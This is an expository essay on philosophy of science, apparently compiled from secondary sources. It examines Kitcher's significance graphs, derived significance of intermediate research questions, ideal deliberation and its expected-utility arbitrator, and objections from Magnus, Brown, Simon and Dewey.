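# How intermediate research questions inherit significance in Kitcher's account, and whether a procedure can choose them

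## How a research question inherits significance

Scientists could ask far more questions than they have time to answer, and most of the answers would interest nobody. Philosophers of science call a question significant when it is worth answering, but they disagree about what makes it so. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher proposes that some questions matter in their own right, because people need the answer or are curious about it. On his account, other significant questions matter because answering them would help answer another question, and they inherit their significance through a chain that ends in need or curiosity. Most of a researcher's week-to-week decisions, such as which part of a problem to attack, which lemma to prove on the way to a theorem, or which experiment to run, concern questions that matter only by inheritance.

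An episode from the history of medicine illustrates the idea. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, takes it from a 1935 book by the bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes syphilis, investigators studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to the disease's cause and perhaps to a treatment. After the bacterium was discovered, the seasonal figures lost their significance, and researchers turned to questions about the bacterium itself. The figures were as accurate as before, and people wanted to be rid of syphilis as much as ever, but the figures were no longer linked to that wish.

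### Significance graphs

Kitcher represents such links in a diagram he calls a significance graph. It is a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with arrows between them. A node can hold a question that workers in a field are asking, a claim they make, a technique, a piece of equipment or a part of the natural world. Each node inherits significance from the nodes whose arrows point to it. Some nodes have no incoming arrows, so their significance must come from outside the graph. A question or practical aim at such a node is called a top-level question. An intermediate question is one that people ask because its answer helps with another question. The significance it has through its links to top-level questions is called derived significance.

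Magnus draws the graph for the syphilis research. The question of how to maintain human health is at the top. Below it are the questions of what causes syphilis and how to treat it, and arrows lead from these to the question about climate and season. Each arrow points to the question that inherits significance. The seasonal question inherited significance because a seasonal pattern might have helped someone identify the cause. Once the bacterium was discovered, the seasonal question no longer inherited that significance, and the arrows to it disappeared.

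Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, mentions several ways to inherit significance. Researchers may need to answer a technical question in order to answer a larger one, data may serve as evidence for a claim, and a comprehensive theory may suggest new experiments. These relations differ a good deal in strength, though Kitcher's graph uses the same arrow for all of them. If nobody can answer the larger question without the technical one, researchers have about as strong a reason to pursue the technical question as they can have for any intermediate question. They have less reason to collect particular data that would support a claim, because other data might do as well. A theory may also suggest an experiment whose result makes little difference to the theory.

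Kitcher's own main example is a partial graph for developmental biology, the study of how organisms grow and take shape. Magnus describes one path through it. Biologists ask how cells switch genes off because the answer bears on the mechanisms of cell division, which matter because the development of organisms matters. Kitcher calls this graph "extremely partial" and draws another that reuses some of the same nodes. A graph can show the perspective of a whole field or trace the significance of a single development, and the two will look different. Kitcher regards them as compatible and useful for different purposes, and Magnus warns against treating any of them as more than an illustration of how questions inherit significance. Anyone who wanted to use a significance graph in a selection procedure would therefore first have to decide which graph to draw.

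The arrows also don't form a tidy hierarchy with grand theory at the top and detail at the bottom, since a single experiment can sit below several top-level questions at once. Kitcher discusses Dolly, the sheep cloned from an adult cell, in the book's seventh chapter, which *Unacceptable Images* introduces. Dolly's significance comes partly from broad questions about how organisms develop and partly from her agricultural and medical promise. Investigators who then try nuclear transfer (putting the nucleus of a donor cell into an egg) with other cells or other mammals may be satisfying curiosity about which animals are easiest to clone, and may also be advancing practical projects.

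Kitcher means each graph to make explicit "what workers in the field know at the time", and he expects it to change as the field does. Magnus considers and rejects an amendment under which the graph would show the true connections, whether or not anyone had recognized them. Under that amendment, an arrow ran from the nature of heredity to Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas all along, even though few people in the nineteenth century would have drawn it and the experiments received little recognition until years after his death. The problem is that if the people choosing a research agenda already had the graph of true connections, they would already know the facts it encodes and would never choose to investigate them. Yet those connections are often what needs research. An arrow is therefore best understood as a belief, held at a certain time, that one answer would help with another. Such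 beliefs can be mistaken, and people can stop holding them, as they did with the one about seasons and syphilis.

A question that loses its arrows can still be good science. Jeremy Simon objected to Kitcher that if science aims at significant truth, and significance depends on a community's interests, then a distant change of interests could make a scientific project unscientific. Magnus imagines an epidemiologist still counting cases in the tropics when somebody half a world away identifies the microbe. The count remains honest science with sound methods, but it has become trivial, and Magnus argues that triviality is the only fault that Kitcher's notion of significance picks out.

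### The case against interest-free significance

Kitcher did not always tie significance to what people care about. Pirtle's *Democratizing Nanotechnology* (2007) reports that he argued in an earlier book, *The Advancement of Science* (1993), that the sciences might converge on an ultimate store of explanations, which would make some research significant whatever anyone's social or political concerns. Helen Longino's *Science and the Common Good* (2002) identifies his rejection of any single standard of significance as the main departure from those earlier views. This change matters greatly for choosing intermediate questions, because a single standard would rank them the same way for every community, and researchers could in principle use that ranking without asking what anybody wanted.

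Kitcher's argument against it begins by supposing that cartographers aimed at an ideal atlas, a set of maps that would serve every purpose. Brown gives three examples of useful maps. A topographic map records elevation in detail but is a poor guide to a city's streets. An electoral map leaves out roads, rivers and towns and keeps the boundaries of districts and how they voted. A subway map is better for distorting distances and sometimes even compass directions. Each map is useful largely because of what its maker left out, and the maker can decide what to leave out only by knowing the user's purpose. Only the territory itself contains enough information for every purpose, so no atlas could serve them all. Kitcher thinks that science, likewise, cannot record everything, so it needs a principle of selection, which people's purposes supply.

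A defender of a single standard could reply that science has an aim of its own. Kitcher considers the traditional candidates: finding the laws of nature, giving a unified account of nature, and discovering the fundamental causal processes. He asks why achieving each would be valuable, and finds no good answer once practical and theological answers are excluded. He takes most seriously the idea that science aims at objective understanding, which it would achieve by providing explanations. These explanations would have to form a system to separate important truths from banal ones, because a list with one explanation for each context in which somebody might want one would have room for every truth.

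The unity of science would provide the system. On this view, scientists could define the terms of biology or psychology in the vocabulary of a more basic science, and so reduce the laws of one to the laws of the other. Brown sets out Kitcher's reasons for thinking that the project has failed. The successful reductions concern individual laws or small clusters of laws, and much of science has little to do with general laws. Nobody seems close to definitions linking the vocabulary of psychology to that of physics. Even where a reduction exists, it may not explain anything that people wanted explained. Kitcher's example is the ratio of male to female births. An account of the physics and chemistry behind each birth would not make the trend more intelligible, but an account in terms of selection pressure would.

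Two fallback standards that avoid appealing to interests also fail. The first counts a truth as significant if it belongs to the complete causal story of some event, but every truth belongs to some causal story. The causal story is also often not the explanation people need, as when a system ends up in the same equilibrium wherever it starts. The second counts how many explanations each truth contributes to, but every truth contributes to infinitely many. These failures don't prove that an interest-free standard is impossible, and a philosopher might still come up with a better candidate. But each proposal either admits every truth or needs someone to say which explanations are worth having, and that judgment brings interests back in.

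Magnus adds an argument that bears directly on intermediate questions. Leading to the discovery of further truths is not enough to make a truth significant, because a truth that helps people catalogue trivia is not important on that account. The further truths must be significant themselves. If their significance also lies in what they lead to, the same problem arises for those later discoveries, and so on, which threatens a regress.

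Counting truths does not stop the regress, because almost any inquiry could lead to infinitely many of them, and the totals would not differ in any useful way. One can still say that a body of truths is more significant than another if it contains all of the other's truths and more. Magnus accepts this principle but points out that it helps little. Rival theories are rarely related in this way, and someone who thinks significance depends on interests can accept the principle too. It also does not specify how much significance the extra truths add.

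If research questions inherit their significance from other questions, something must matter in its own right. Michael Bishop and J.D. Trout propose that discovering the physical or social structure of the world has value in itself, so physicists have a reason to look for the Higgs boson whether or not anything practical comes of it. Magnus objects that they give no argument that such reasons are objective. Kitcher instead says that claims about significance always refer, explicitly or implicitly, to particular inquirers.

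Kitcher does not extend this to truth. In his example, a chemist says he only wants to analyse the molecules. Kitcher thinks it would be absurd for a critic to reply that the values of some social class are present in the structures the chemist reports. But it is fair to ask why the chemist is working on those molecules. Perhaps an earlier generation studied certain compounds to protect workers from a hazardous environment, and the compounds stayed on the agenda after everyone had forgotten that purpose. So a question may owe its place in today's graph to a goal that no longer appears there. This possibility is troubling for anyone choosing the next question, because the history of a field explains why its questions look important without showing that they still are.

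### Practical need and natural curiosity

Significance enters the graph at the top from two sources, one of which is practical need. Magnus's plainest example is research on how to maximise the yield of nuclear warheads, which interests people only because of military aims or the money that military customers pay. Needs in health, food and industry make research significant in the same way.

Kitcher adds natural curiosity to need as a source of significance. If need were the only source, truths would matter only for the control over nature they give. Curiosity makes some questions matter apart from any use, such as how living things function and grow, what the past was like, and what lies beyond the earth. Kitcher observes that people expect one another to see the point of such questions and think something is missing in those who do not. Magnus mentions a child in a museum looking up at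 the jaws of a *Tyrannosaurus*. Studying fossil dinosaurs may help date rock layers, and so help people find minerals, but the child's interest does not depend on this. Kitcher calls his appeal to curiosity commonplace, and it is disputed whether curiosity is steady enough to be a source of significance. The structure of the graph requires only that people treat some questions as worth answering for their own sake.

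Almost every question below the top of the graph draws its significance from both sources. Kitcher imagines a range of researchers who all work on cloning. At one end is an embryologist with no interest in farming, and at the other is a breeder who only wants a better pig. The researchers between them care about both, in slightly different proportions. Even if they all worked on the same node of the same graph and agreed about every arrow, they would value the experiment differently.

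### What the graph leaves out

A significance graph shows that a question matters and through what connections, but it contains no numbers. Magnus names two gaps that follow from this. The graph does not combine the concerns of people who begin from different top-level questions, and it does not show how significant one project is compared with another. Kitcher turns to ideal deliberation, an imagined discussion among informed citizens, to fill both gaps.

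A comparison in the opening pages of *Unacceptable Images* illustrates the gap. Around the time that molecular biologists persuaded the United States Congress to pay for mapping and sequencing the human genome, physicists sought public money for the superconducting supercollider, a machine for smashing particles together at energies nobody had reached before, but failed. Both projects had arrows leading into them. The genome project drew on hopes for medicine, commercial advantage in biotechnology and the needs of basic biology. The supercollider, which would have cost about ten times as much, drew on a line of inquiry into the constituents of matter that had already produced the atomic theory and the discovery of quarks. A legislator with complete and correct significance graphs for both projects would have known why each had supporters, but would still have had to decide what to fund.

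The same thing happens on a smaller scale. The investigators who studied syphilis by season might have thought they had an even chance of learning something about the cause, or only one chance in a thousand. The graph would be identical in both cases, but a sensible person would spend very different amounts of effort. A decision theorist would want to estimate the value of information, which is the expected gain from having an answer before deciding, and the arrows do not provide that estimate.

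Brown gives two reasons to doubt that the weights can be recovered by counting arrows. The first involves Descartes's evil demon, who deceives people about everything. If there were such a demon, nobody could trust any observation or reasoning, so the question whether it exists is connected to every field, yet no scientist regards it as pressing. Brown also thinks a new area of inquiry can quickly become important even though it has only thin connections to earlier work. If he is right on either count, the number of arrows is a poor guide to a question's significance.

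Weighting the top-level questions would not be enough either. In the syphilis case, people presumably cared about health as much after the discovery as before it, yet the seasonal study lost all its worth because someone else had found the cause by another route. Derived significance thus depends on what other people have already found and what they are likely to find before the work is done. A researcher who knows the goals perfectly may therefore still misjudge a subproblem.

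### Three meanings of "mechanical"

If a community has stated what it wants from research, how far do those goals determine which intermediate questions its researchers should take up, and can a mechanical procedure decide what the goals leave open? Here, a procedure is mechanical if it needs no further human judgement once someone has set it up. Three different kinds of procedure fit this definition, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

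The most ambitious procedure would be an algorithm that takes the goals and the state of the field and is guaranteed to return the best question to ask next. Kitcher recalls in *Organizing Inquiry* that Bacon and Descartes both wanted something similar, a method of discovery that later inquirers could follow whatever they were investigating. In the twentieth century an influential group of philosophers denied that any general method of discovery existed, and more recently other scholars have tried to revive the idea with formal techniques.

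Kitcher illustrates his view with his family's search for a lost dog. Four people had two or three hours to search two likely routes before the coyotes became active. Given probabilities for each route and the number of searchers each one needed, there would be a best way to divide the family up, and even without those figures it was clear that all four should not walk together. Chemists with two possible methods for finding the structure of a molecule are in a similar position. These cases are tractable because the goal is local and definite. Kitcher sees two difficulties in organising inquiry as a whole. Any measure of the value of knowledge will embody current ideas of significance, which the research may change before its results come in. And to estimate how likely various methods are to succeed, one might already need to know most of what the research was supposed to discover. He concludes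 that one can avoid very bad strategies but should not expect to identify the best. These doubts about inquiry in general leave room for an algorithm with a guarantee in some narrow domain where somebody has fixed the goal and the options beforehand.

Kitcher's account of ideal deliberation includes something more modest, a fixed rule applied to given values and probabilities. The deliberators list the outcomes they want and say how much they want each. Experts estimate the chance that a given project will deliver each outcome. A disinterested arbitrator then compares the ways of distributing a budget that respect the agreed moral limits and picks the one with the greatest expected utility. If *u*(*o*) is the value of outcome *o*, and *p*(*o* | *a*) is its probability under allocation *a*, the arbitrator chooses the *a* that maximizes the sum of *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*) over all outcomes.

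Applying this rule is mechanical, because all the judgement has gone into the inputs. Kitcher adds that the rule is precise only in the simplest case, when the experts agree on exact probabilities. Where they disagree, or can offer only a range, the procedure is no longer mechanical, and he supposes in a footnote that the arbitrator proceeds as intelligent and reasonable people do when experts diverge.

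The remaining possibility is a system trained on past choices and their results, which chooses questions without having to justify its choices. Its human counterpart is taste. A review of Kitcher's book in American Scientist describes how the physicist Richard Feynman wondered why some scientists made one important discovery after another while others with equal technical skill did not. He decided that the productive ones chose important problems, and that a problem is important if solving it also helps explain other problems in unexpected ways. The reviewer calls the ability to choose such problems scientific good taste, and remarks that some people have it and others don't. Feynman's test would start the regress that Magnus describes if it were taken as a complete theory of significance, because it would still have to explain which of those other problems matter. But it comes close to Kitcher's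 description of a good intermediate question.

A person with good taste in research questions may be unable to explain how they choose them, and colleagues trust them because their earlier choices turned out well. A trained system, including a present-day AI system, could earn trust the same way. But somebody has to decide what counts as a good outcome and how long to wait before judging it. Mendel's work won little recognition in his lifetime, so judging his choice of problem by that recognition would have given it a low score.

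## Stating the goals at the top and revising them

Somebody has to say what counts as a good outcome before anyone can choose questions that lead to it. Kitcher settles this by appeal to an imagined discussion that he calls ideal deliberation. He doesn't expect any society to hold the discussion, and he suspects that trying to hold it with a whole population would be an extraordinarily bad idea. He uses it as a standard, by which science is well-ordered when its institutions, however they work, arrive at the agenda that the discussion would have produced.

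To decide which research to pursue, Kitcher begins with people's preferences and lets information and argument change them. His model is a family planning a free evening. They explain what they would like to do and how strongly they feel about it, learn more about the options and each other, and settle on a plan that nobody finds too unattractive. He rejects a majority vote on research projects because he expects voters who know little about the options to favour quick benefits and a few fashionable topics. He also rejects ranking research by how far it serves ends that a philosopher considers worth pursuing whatever people want, because he doubts that anyone can separate what is good for a person from what that person would prefer on reflection.

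### The deliberators, the experts and the arbitrator

In Kitcher's ideal deliberation, deliberators say what they want and how much, experts estimate probabilities, and an arbitrator does the final calculation. The deliberators represent the range of outlooks in the society. Before they list what they want, they study the significance graphs of the sciences to see how lines of research bear on things they already wanted. They then exchange lists, explain their reasons and revise their lists out of respect for one another's needs. If everyone ends up with the same list, the group adopts it. If the lists differ but everyone would accept some list as fair, they adopt that one, voting if there are several. Otherwise they vote on all the lists that any of them considers fair. Kitcher concedes that such voting can give strange results. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for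 combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short set of reasonable-looking conditions in every case. Kitcher hopes that the problem arises only in far-fetched situations.

The deliberators find the experts by following a chain of deference from scientists in general to the people those scientists trust in a field, and then to the people trusted in a subfield. Anyone with a personal stake in a project does not judge it. The arbitrator finds the best allocation for every possible budget size, and the deliberators choose among the resulting agendas, by vote if necessary.

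None of the three parties chooses an intermediate question. How to pursue a project is decided in a later phase, about which Kitcher says little more than that investigators should use the most efficient strategy that the moral limits allow. But the experts' judgements about intermediate questions still affect the calculation. An expert who gives a project one chance in five of producing a treatment must have some idea which subproblems the investigators will attack and how much each solution would help. The expert combines these judgements into a single number, and the arbitrator can't recover them from it.

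### What the arbitrator can calculate

Much of the arbitrator's job is arithmetic. Suppose the deliberators want a treatment for some disease, which they value at 10, and an answer to a question about the early Earth, which they want purely out of curiosity and value at 4. Allocation X gives a 0.2 chance of the treatment and a 0.5 chance of the answer, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Allocation Y gives chances of 0.3 and 0.1, so its expected utility is 3.4. The arbitrator should therefore choose X.

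The result depends on the size of the values as well as their order. If the deliberators value the answer about the early Earth at 2, X comes to 3 and Y to 3.2, and the arbitrator should switch to Y, although everyone still ranks the treatment above the answer. The switch happens at 2.5. If a community can only rank its goals, the arbitrator therefore lacks the information needed to choose between X and Y. A rough value is enough only if its whole range falls on one side of 2.5.

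The arbitrator may not get exact probabilities either. Kitcher allows that experts may disagree or offer only a range, and that deliberators may disagree about which experts to trust. So instead of one number, he gives the arbitrator a full record of which groups count as experts, how many well-informed deliberators back each group in view of its past performance, and what each group thinks the chances are. The arbitrator then looks for the allocations that best fit the majority view among the people most often regarded as experts.

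In the example, suppose 60 per cent of the deliberators trust a group that puts the chance of a treatment under Y at 0.3, and the other 40 per cent trust a group that puts it at 0.5. An arbitrator who follows the majority values Y at 3.4 and chooses X. One who averages the two estimates, weighted by their support, gets a chance of 0.38, which makes Y worth 4.2, and chooses Y. The same difficulty arises if a single group offers a range from 0.3 to 0.5. A cautious arbitrator would use the bottom of the range and choose X, while one who used the midpoint would choose Y. Fixing one of these rules in advance would make the procedure mechanical again, but the list of goals gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

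### Who draws the graph

Simon (2006), in *The Proper Ends of Science*, argues that Kitcher's account of science ultimately depends on moral concepts, and tries to describe a goal for science that doesn't depend on them. In the passage that Magnus quotes, Simon treats the significance graph as the product of ideal deliberation. On this reading, one can find out whether a question is significant only by looking for it on the graph or repeating the deliberation that produced it. If that were right, nobody could judge a subproblem without asking what the whole community would say about it.

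Magnus replies that the deliberators decide which questions and problems matter in their own right, and the experts then use the best science available to work out which other questions would help with those. A community can't create an arrow by voting for it. In the syphilis case, citizens could decide that health mattered, but it took medical knowledge to judge whether seasonal figures might point to the cause. Magnus adds that the final allocation doesn't determine a graph either, since a community might pay for cloning sheep to advance developmental biology, to help ranchers, or because people find sheep interesting.

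Magnus's reading of the 2001 book is better, since Kitcher has the deliberators study significance graphs before they write their lists. But then experts have to draw a graph before the deliberators have decided what belongs at the top, presumably using the top-level questions their field already has. The deliberators therefore learn what a field could do from a graph that already contains its members' views about what is worth doing, and some of those views may end up in their lists.

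Simon also worries that a community would stifle good research if it supported only questions with wide approval. He cites Galileo, Boyle and Semmelweis, whose questions interested few people at the time, and he would count a question as significant if even one person cares about the answer. This protects the lone investigator but does little to help anyone choose between questions, because almost every question interests somebody. Magnus answers that deliberators who know how often research brings surprises could set aside something for long shots, but he admits that they still wouldn't know which ones to back.

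### Stating a practical goal

Kitcher's discussion of the human genome project gives reason for caution about stating practical goals, even if they look easier to state than goals of curiosity. The project's champions told Congress about medical breakthroughs, and the public took them to mean that cures were close. The immediate practical result was going to be many genetic tests, often for conditions that doctors could do little about. Most of the scientists had a different motive. They expected sequencing technology and the genomes of other organisms to let biologists take on large questions about physiology and development, with medical benefits a long way off. Kitcher thinks this was a good reason and that well-informed citizens might well have accepted it. But since the public expected cures, researchers came under pressure to produce short-term solutions. Someone who chose subproblems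 in good faith to serve the advertised goal would have neglected the slow work that best justified the project.

People can also state a goal honestly without noticing that the concern behind it applies more widely. One aim of the genome project was to prevent the births of children with devastating genetic diseases. Kitcher points out that if the underlying concern is the quality of children's lives, it applies equally to the million or so American children then living in apartments with toxic levels of lead. Techniques for removing lead already existed. An arbitrator given the goal "prevent genetic disease" would never consider them, while one given the goal "spare children from severely damaged lives" might rank them above sequencing. Whoever decides how general the wording should be has therefore already made much of the choice.

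### Putting a number on curiosity

Magnus's main argument concerns the other source of significance. He borrows it from the debate over a theory of well-being on which the best life for a person is the one she would choose if she knew what all her possible lives were like. David Sobel and Connie Rosati object that what people notice and care about depends on the order and context in which they receive information. Since there is no natural order for presenting possible lives, there may be no single life she would choose.

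Magnus thinks some practical goals escape the problem. A deliberator who knows nothing about farming can recognize a banana blight as a problem when farmers tell her about it, because she eats bananas. Curiosity varies more with circumstances. Teachers know that students' interest depends on how a subject is presented, on the students' temperament, and even on whether the class meets before lunch or the room has windows. Ideal deliberation doesn't specify such details, so Magnus argues that there is no fact about which questions would interest the deliberators. The ideal therefore doesn't determine an exact agenda for basic research, such as how much to spend on space exploration rather than particle physics.

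In the example above, the deliberators might value an answer about the early Earth at 4 if they heard about it in the morning and at 2 if they heard about it at the end of a long day, and the arbitrator would have to change the allocation. A defender of Kitcher could imagine the discussion in many settings and average the results, though someone would have to decide which settings to include. The argument counts against an exact agenda but has little force against many rough comparisons, because deliberators would find some questions more interesting than others in almost any setting.

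Magnus's conclusion is about this strong. He still regards curiosity as a real source of significance, but he thinks people should use the ideal to criticize existing arrangements rather than to derive the right one. They can object, for instance, when research on a mild complaint that affects a few people crowds out research on a severe one that affects many. He also doubts that everyone could take part in the discussion. A religious zealot who regards science as the enemy of faith wouldn't believe any of the experts' reports. A person who had built her identity around astrology might no longer be herself if she fully accepted astronomy. Magnus would exclude both and doesn't find the restriction severe, but it requires somebody to decide whose goals count before anyone states them.

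### Brown's objections and his alternative

Brown doubts that curiosity can make scientific questions significant in the way Kitcher claims. Kitcher asked what would be so valuable about discovering the laws of nature. In the first of his four objections, Brown asks the same about answering the questions that are supposed to excite natural curiosity, and finds that Kitcher can say only that people who don't see the point are dull. A believer in laws of nature could say that too. The second objection is that curiosity is a feeling, and seems too subjective to support the whole epistemic significance of science. The third is that practical goals would outweigh curiosity, because a mild feeling counts for very little beside pressing needs.

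The last objection is that curiosity varies from field to field. The Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist Salvador Luria admitted that he lacked enthusiasm for the big problems of the universe and the early Earth. If the deliberators are like Luria, Kitcher must lower the standing of physics and astronomy. If he instead lets physicists decide whether their questions matter, he stops judging the aims of science by what informed citizens would choose.

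The third objection is weaker than it looks, because the deliberators set the weights. If need always outweighed the other considerations, that would be because informed people wanted it to, and Brown would have to show that they were wrong. The objection about Luria adds to Magnus's point that one person's curiosity changes with the setting. Brown argues that curiosity also differs from person to person in any setting.

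Brown's alternative comes from the American pragmatists. Charles Peirce distinguished real doubt from doubt that exists only on paper. Writing down a question doesn't start an inquiry. Real doubt is felt, and it interrupts what the doubter was doing, as when a walker in the woods comes to an unexpected fork in the path. John Dewey located the trouble in the whole situation, not just in the person's mind. For example, a physician sees familiar symptoms and prescribes the usual antibiotic. There is nothing to investigate unless the drug fails, in which case the normal practice has broken down and the physician has to find out why.

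On Brown's account, a line of research is significant only if it addresses a real problem of this kind. How significant it is depends on how important the disrupted practice is and how badly the problem disrupts it. A slight uncertainty about the side effects of vaccines matters a good deal because vaccination is very important to medicine. A problem that disrupted the foundations of high-energy physics could matter even to someone who placed very little value on the field. The practice doesn't have to be useful. For example, Brown says doubt can block composing a concerto or constructing an axiomatic system in mathematics.

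This would change what a researcher looks at when choosing an intermediate question. On Kitcher's account she follows the arrows up to something people need or are curious about, whereas on Brown's she can start from whatever is holding up the work. If an instrument keeps giving readings nobody can explain, she has a reason to investigate before anyone has settled how much the public cares about the field.

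Brown still has to explain what makes a practice important. He says that scientific practices come to matter through a complex history, and that it is more certain that they matter than why. But the chemists in Kitcher's example, who go on studying certain compounds after everyone has forgotten the reason, also have a practice, and an obstacle to it would be a real problem for them. To call that problem minor, Brown needs a way to tell that their practice is unimportant. Here his account brings in social, ethical and political values, which Kitcher's deliberators were supposed to supply. Brown also doesn't give the arbitrator any numbers. He plots significance on a diagram with two axes, importance and disturbance, but warns against reading coordinates off it. He thinks that one has to know the practice and have some sympathy with the people engaged in it to understand how significant a problem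 is.

### Kitcher's later answers

Kitcher later changed his theory in ways that let him answer much of this criticism. Brown describes a reversal in his review of Kitcher's *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). In the 2001 book, scientists could work out what was significant and pass the result to the deliberators, who then applied their moral and political values. In the 2011 book, the significant problems are the ones that the ideal discussion picks out, and significance graphs are mostly a way of explaining research to people. If Magnus is right, Simon misread the 2001 book, but his reading comes close to Kitcher's later view.

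Kitcher's *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (2013) states that view briefly. Deliberators from all points of view correct their factual errors and work out a research plan that would advance everyone's projects as far as possible. The significant questions are those included in the plan. Kitcher insists that there is no outside source of value, and that people have only their own appraisals and their efforts to understand one another. So when Brown asks why knowing the answer to some question of pure theory would be so valuable, Kitcher could reply that well-informed people who had listened to everyone's needs would still want to know it. A believer in laws of nature could defend her aim the same way, but she would then be appealing to people's interests, as Kitcher wanted her to admit.

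Kitcher also addresses the worry that practical needs would leave no room for curiosity. Thomas Hunt Morgan studied fruit flies when he could have tackled human genetics directly, and his work eventually led to the molecular biology behind much of today's biomedical research. Deliberators who knew this history would sometimes support basic science for practical reasons. They might also agree that some theoretical question interested so many people that answering it was worth more than the practical benefits of other research, though Kitcher accepts that they might decide the other way. The physicists could explain to Luria why their questions fascinate them, but they could not overrule him.

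Magnus's argument still applies after these changes, because nothing in the later account fixes the order in which the deliberators hear about the questions. Kitcher considers a similar worry, that nature is too unpredictable for judgements of significance to be worth making. He replies that families plan for an uncertain future all the time and would be foolish to give up and choose at random. This is a good reason to deliberate, but it doesn't make the result exact.

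There is also a limit to how well informed the deliberators can be. Whitcomb (2018), in *Some Epistemic Roles for Curiosity*, considers the proposal that a truth is significant if it answers a question that a fully informed person would be curious about. It fails because people usually stop being curious about a question once they know the answer, so a person who knew all the facts would find none of them significant. He thinks Kitcher's original approach, which starts from what people are actually curious about, is more promising, though he wants a fuller account of what makes one truth relevant to another. Kitcher's deliberators learn the current state of knowledge and have their mistakes corrected, but they aren't told what the research would find.

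The later theory also makes the stated goals more informative. Reliability and precision cost money, so the deliberators have to decide how close to the truth and how reliable an answer must be as they divide the budget. They also have to consider who will use the answer and in what form. If farmers need a rain forecast good enough to choose a week for planting, a study that would make it accurate to the hour inherits no significance from that goal.

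Some practical goals are already clear enough to show that current policy is wrong. Kitcher expects ideal deliberators to divide research funds among equally tractable diseases according to the suffering each causes. By that standard, national research budgets underfund many of the diseases of the world's poor by a factor of 100 or more. He says the gap is so large that it makes little difference whether one measures the burden by deaths alone or includes disability. The principle is much less help in choosing research questions about a particular disease. It might show that malaria deserves more money, but not which question about the parasite to ask next. Applying the principle also requires experts to have a view already about which questions they could answer, because they must judge whether two diseases are equally tractable.

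### Revising the goals

Even well-stated goals may not last as long as the research. Kitcher warns that the value people put on their discoveries afterwards may "differ quite radically" from the value they would have assigned in advance. He mentions that a community might be doomed to regret its choices however it organized inquiry, or might be happy with the results of almost any decision. Either would make it hard to learn from experience, because the community's regret or contentment would not show whether it had chosen well. A change in values also affects any system that learns to choose questions from past results, because someone has to score those results by the old standard or the new one.

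Kitcher's example of an unforeseeable result is Copernicus, a canon lawyer who wanted to help reform the church calendar and ended up proposing a radical revision of astronomy. Given his original goal, the new astronomy was a means to a better calendar, but few people now would consider the calendar more important than the astronomy.

Kitcher's remedy is to deliberate again. In the 2001 book, the deliberators revise their list after the results come in and before anyone applies them, the experts update their probabilities, and the arbitrator draws up new options. In 2013 he adds that the next generation will often have to revise the best judgements of this one. But revised goals can arrive too late. Kitcher describes how this could have happened with the contraceptive pill, without claiming that it did. In his example, before either pill existed, men preferred a pill for women and women preferred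 one for men, and researchers went along with the men. Once the female pill has a head start, a male pill will probably cost more or have worse side effects. An arbitrator who now gave women's preferences their full weight might still recommend the female pill, because women who would prefer a male pill if price and side effects were the same may not prefer it given these disadvantages.

Dewey gives a different reason for revising goals. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he argues that people can't settle how much an end is worth until they consider what it takes to reach it. He uses Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat, and from then on people build houses around pigs and set fire to them. Dewey says this is absurd only because the value of roast pork depends on how people get it. The end includes the loss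 of a house, and a sensible person who learns this reconsiders the end. He also holds that an end, once reached, becomes a means to further ends, so what counts as a means or an end changes as people act. The care people take over the means is better evidence of how much they value something than what they say about it.

Dewey had already applied part of this idea to schooling. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he argues that pupils should at some time appreciate every subject for its own sake, arithmetic as much as poetry, and that a pupil who has never enjoyed arithmetic will make worse use of it when she needs it for something else. If the same holds for research, investigators who regard an intermediate question only as a step towards something else may gain less from it.

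Kitcher's procedure makes some room for Dewey's point. The deliberators choose the size of the budget after seeing what each budget would buy. They may also value an outcome less if they find that scientists could reach it only by methods that a minority considers immoral. In these cases, learning about the means changes what people want. But the deliberators mostly write down what they want before anyone has worked out the means in detail, which researchers often can't do until they are some way into the project. Brown takes a related point from Dewey, that nobody can state a problem in its final form until they have solved it, since they may have to restate it to solve it.

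Kitcher and Dewey therefore give different advice to someone who wants to set goals once and hand them to others. If only Kitcher's worry applied, it would be enough to review the goals at intervals. Researchers could treat them as fixed between reviews, and the main danger would be that they kept pursuing something nobody wanted any longer. If Dewey is right, scheduled reviews are not enough, because the information that ought to change a goal emerges while researchers are choosing subproblems and finding out what each would require. They have no authority to change the goal, and the people who set it don't see those choices. The researchers would need a way to report that a goal requires more than anyone expected, and someone would need the power to reconsider it. The researchers would also need to judge when to make such a report, since almost every worthwhile problem looks too demanding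 at some stage, and a team that reopened its goals at each setback would soon be working on whatever was easiest.

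## Finding the questions that serve a goal

Having a goal isn't enough to identify the questions that would serve it. Rouse (2015), in *Articulating the World*, points out that people practised medicine and farming as crafts before there was a science of either, and nobody could take it for granted that research would improve on the crafts. Someone who wants to cure a disease has a reason to ask whatever would lead to a cure, but which questions those are depends on how the disease works. Finding them takes knowledge of the subject, and researchers can see only the links between questions and the goal that their present knowledge suggests.

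### Four kinds of link

An arrow in a significance graph can stand for several relations. Examples of four appear in the fruit fly genetics that Morgan and his colleagues developed in the early twentieth century, which Rouse discusses at length.

The answer to one research question can be part of the answer to another. Before DNA sequencing, geneticists could locate a gene only relative to other genes on the same chromosome. They had to find out which chromosome it was on and how far it was from its neighbours, and those two answers together made up the answer to where the gene was.

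An answer can also be evidence for a claim. In breeding experiments, Morgan's group counted how often traits that flies usually inherited together were inherited separately, and compared the counts with visible changes in the chromosomes. The counts were not part of the claim that genes lie on chromosomes, but their match with the visible changes supported it. A question is linked to a claim in this way only if its answer might have been different had the claim been false.

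A technique or instrument can make other questions answerable. Morgan's group needed a standard breeding stock of flies to compare the results of different crosses, although building the stock told them nothing about heredity. A technique can stay significant after researchers have settled the question they developed it for, and it influences what they ask next. Rouse notes that biologists study a small number of species in great detail. They often chose those species partly by luck, and now prefer them because they already know so much about them. The fruit fly became a leading species for research on development even though its early development is atypical. A question about flies may therefore seem closely linked to development in general mainly because flies are convenient.

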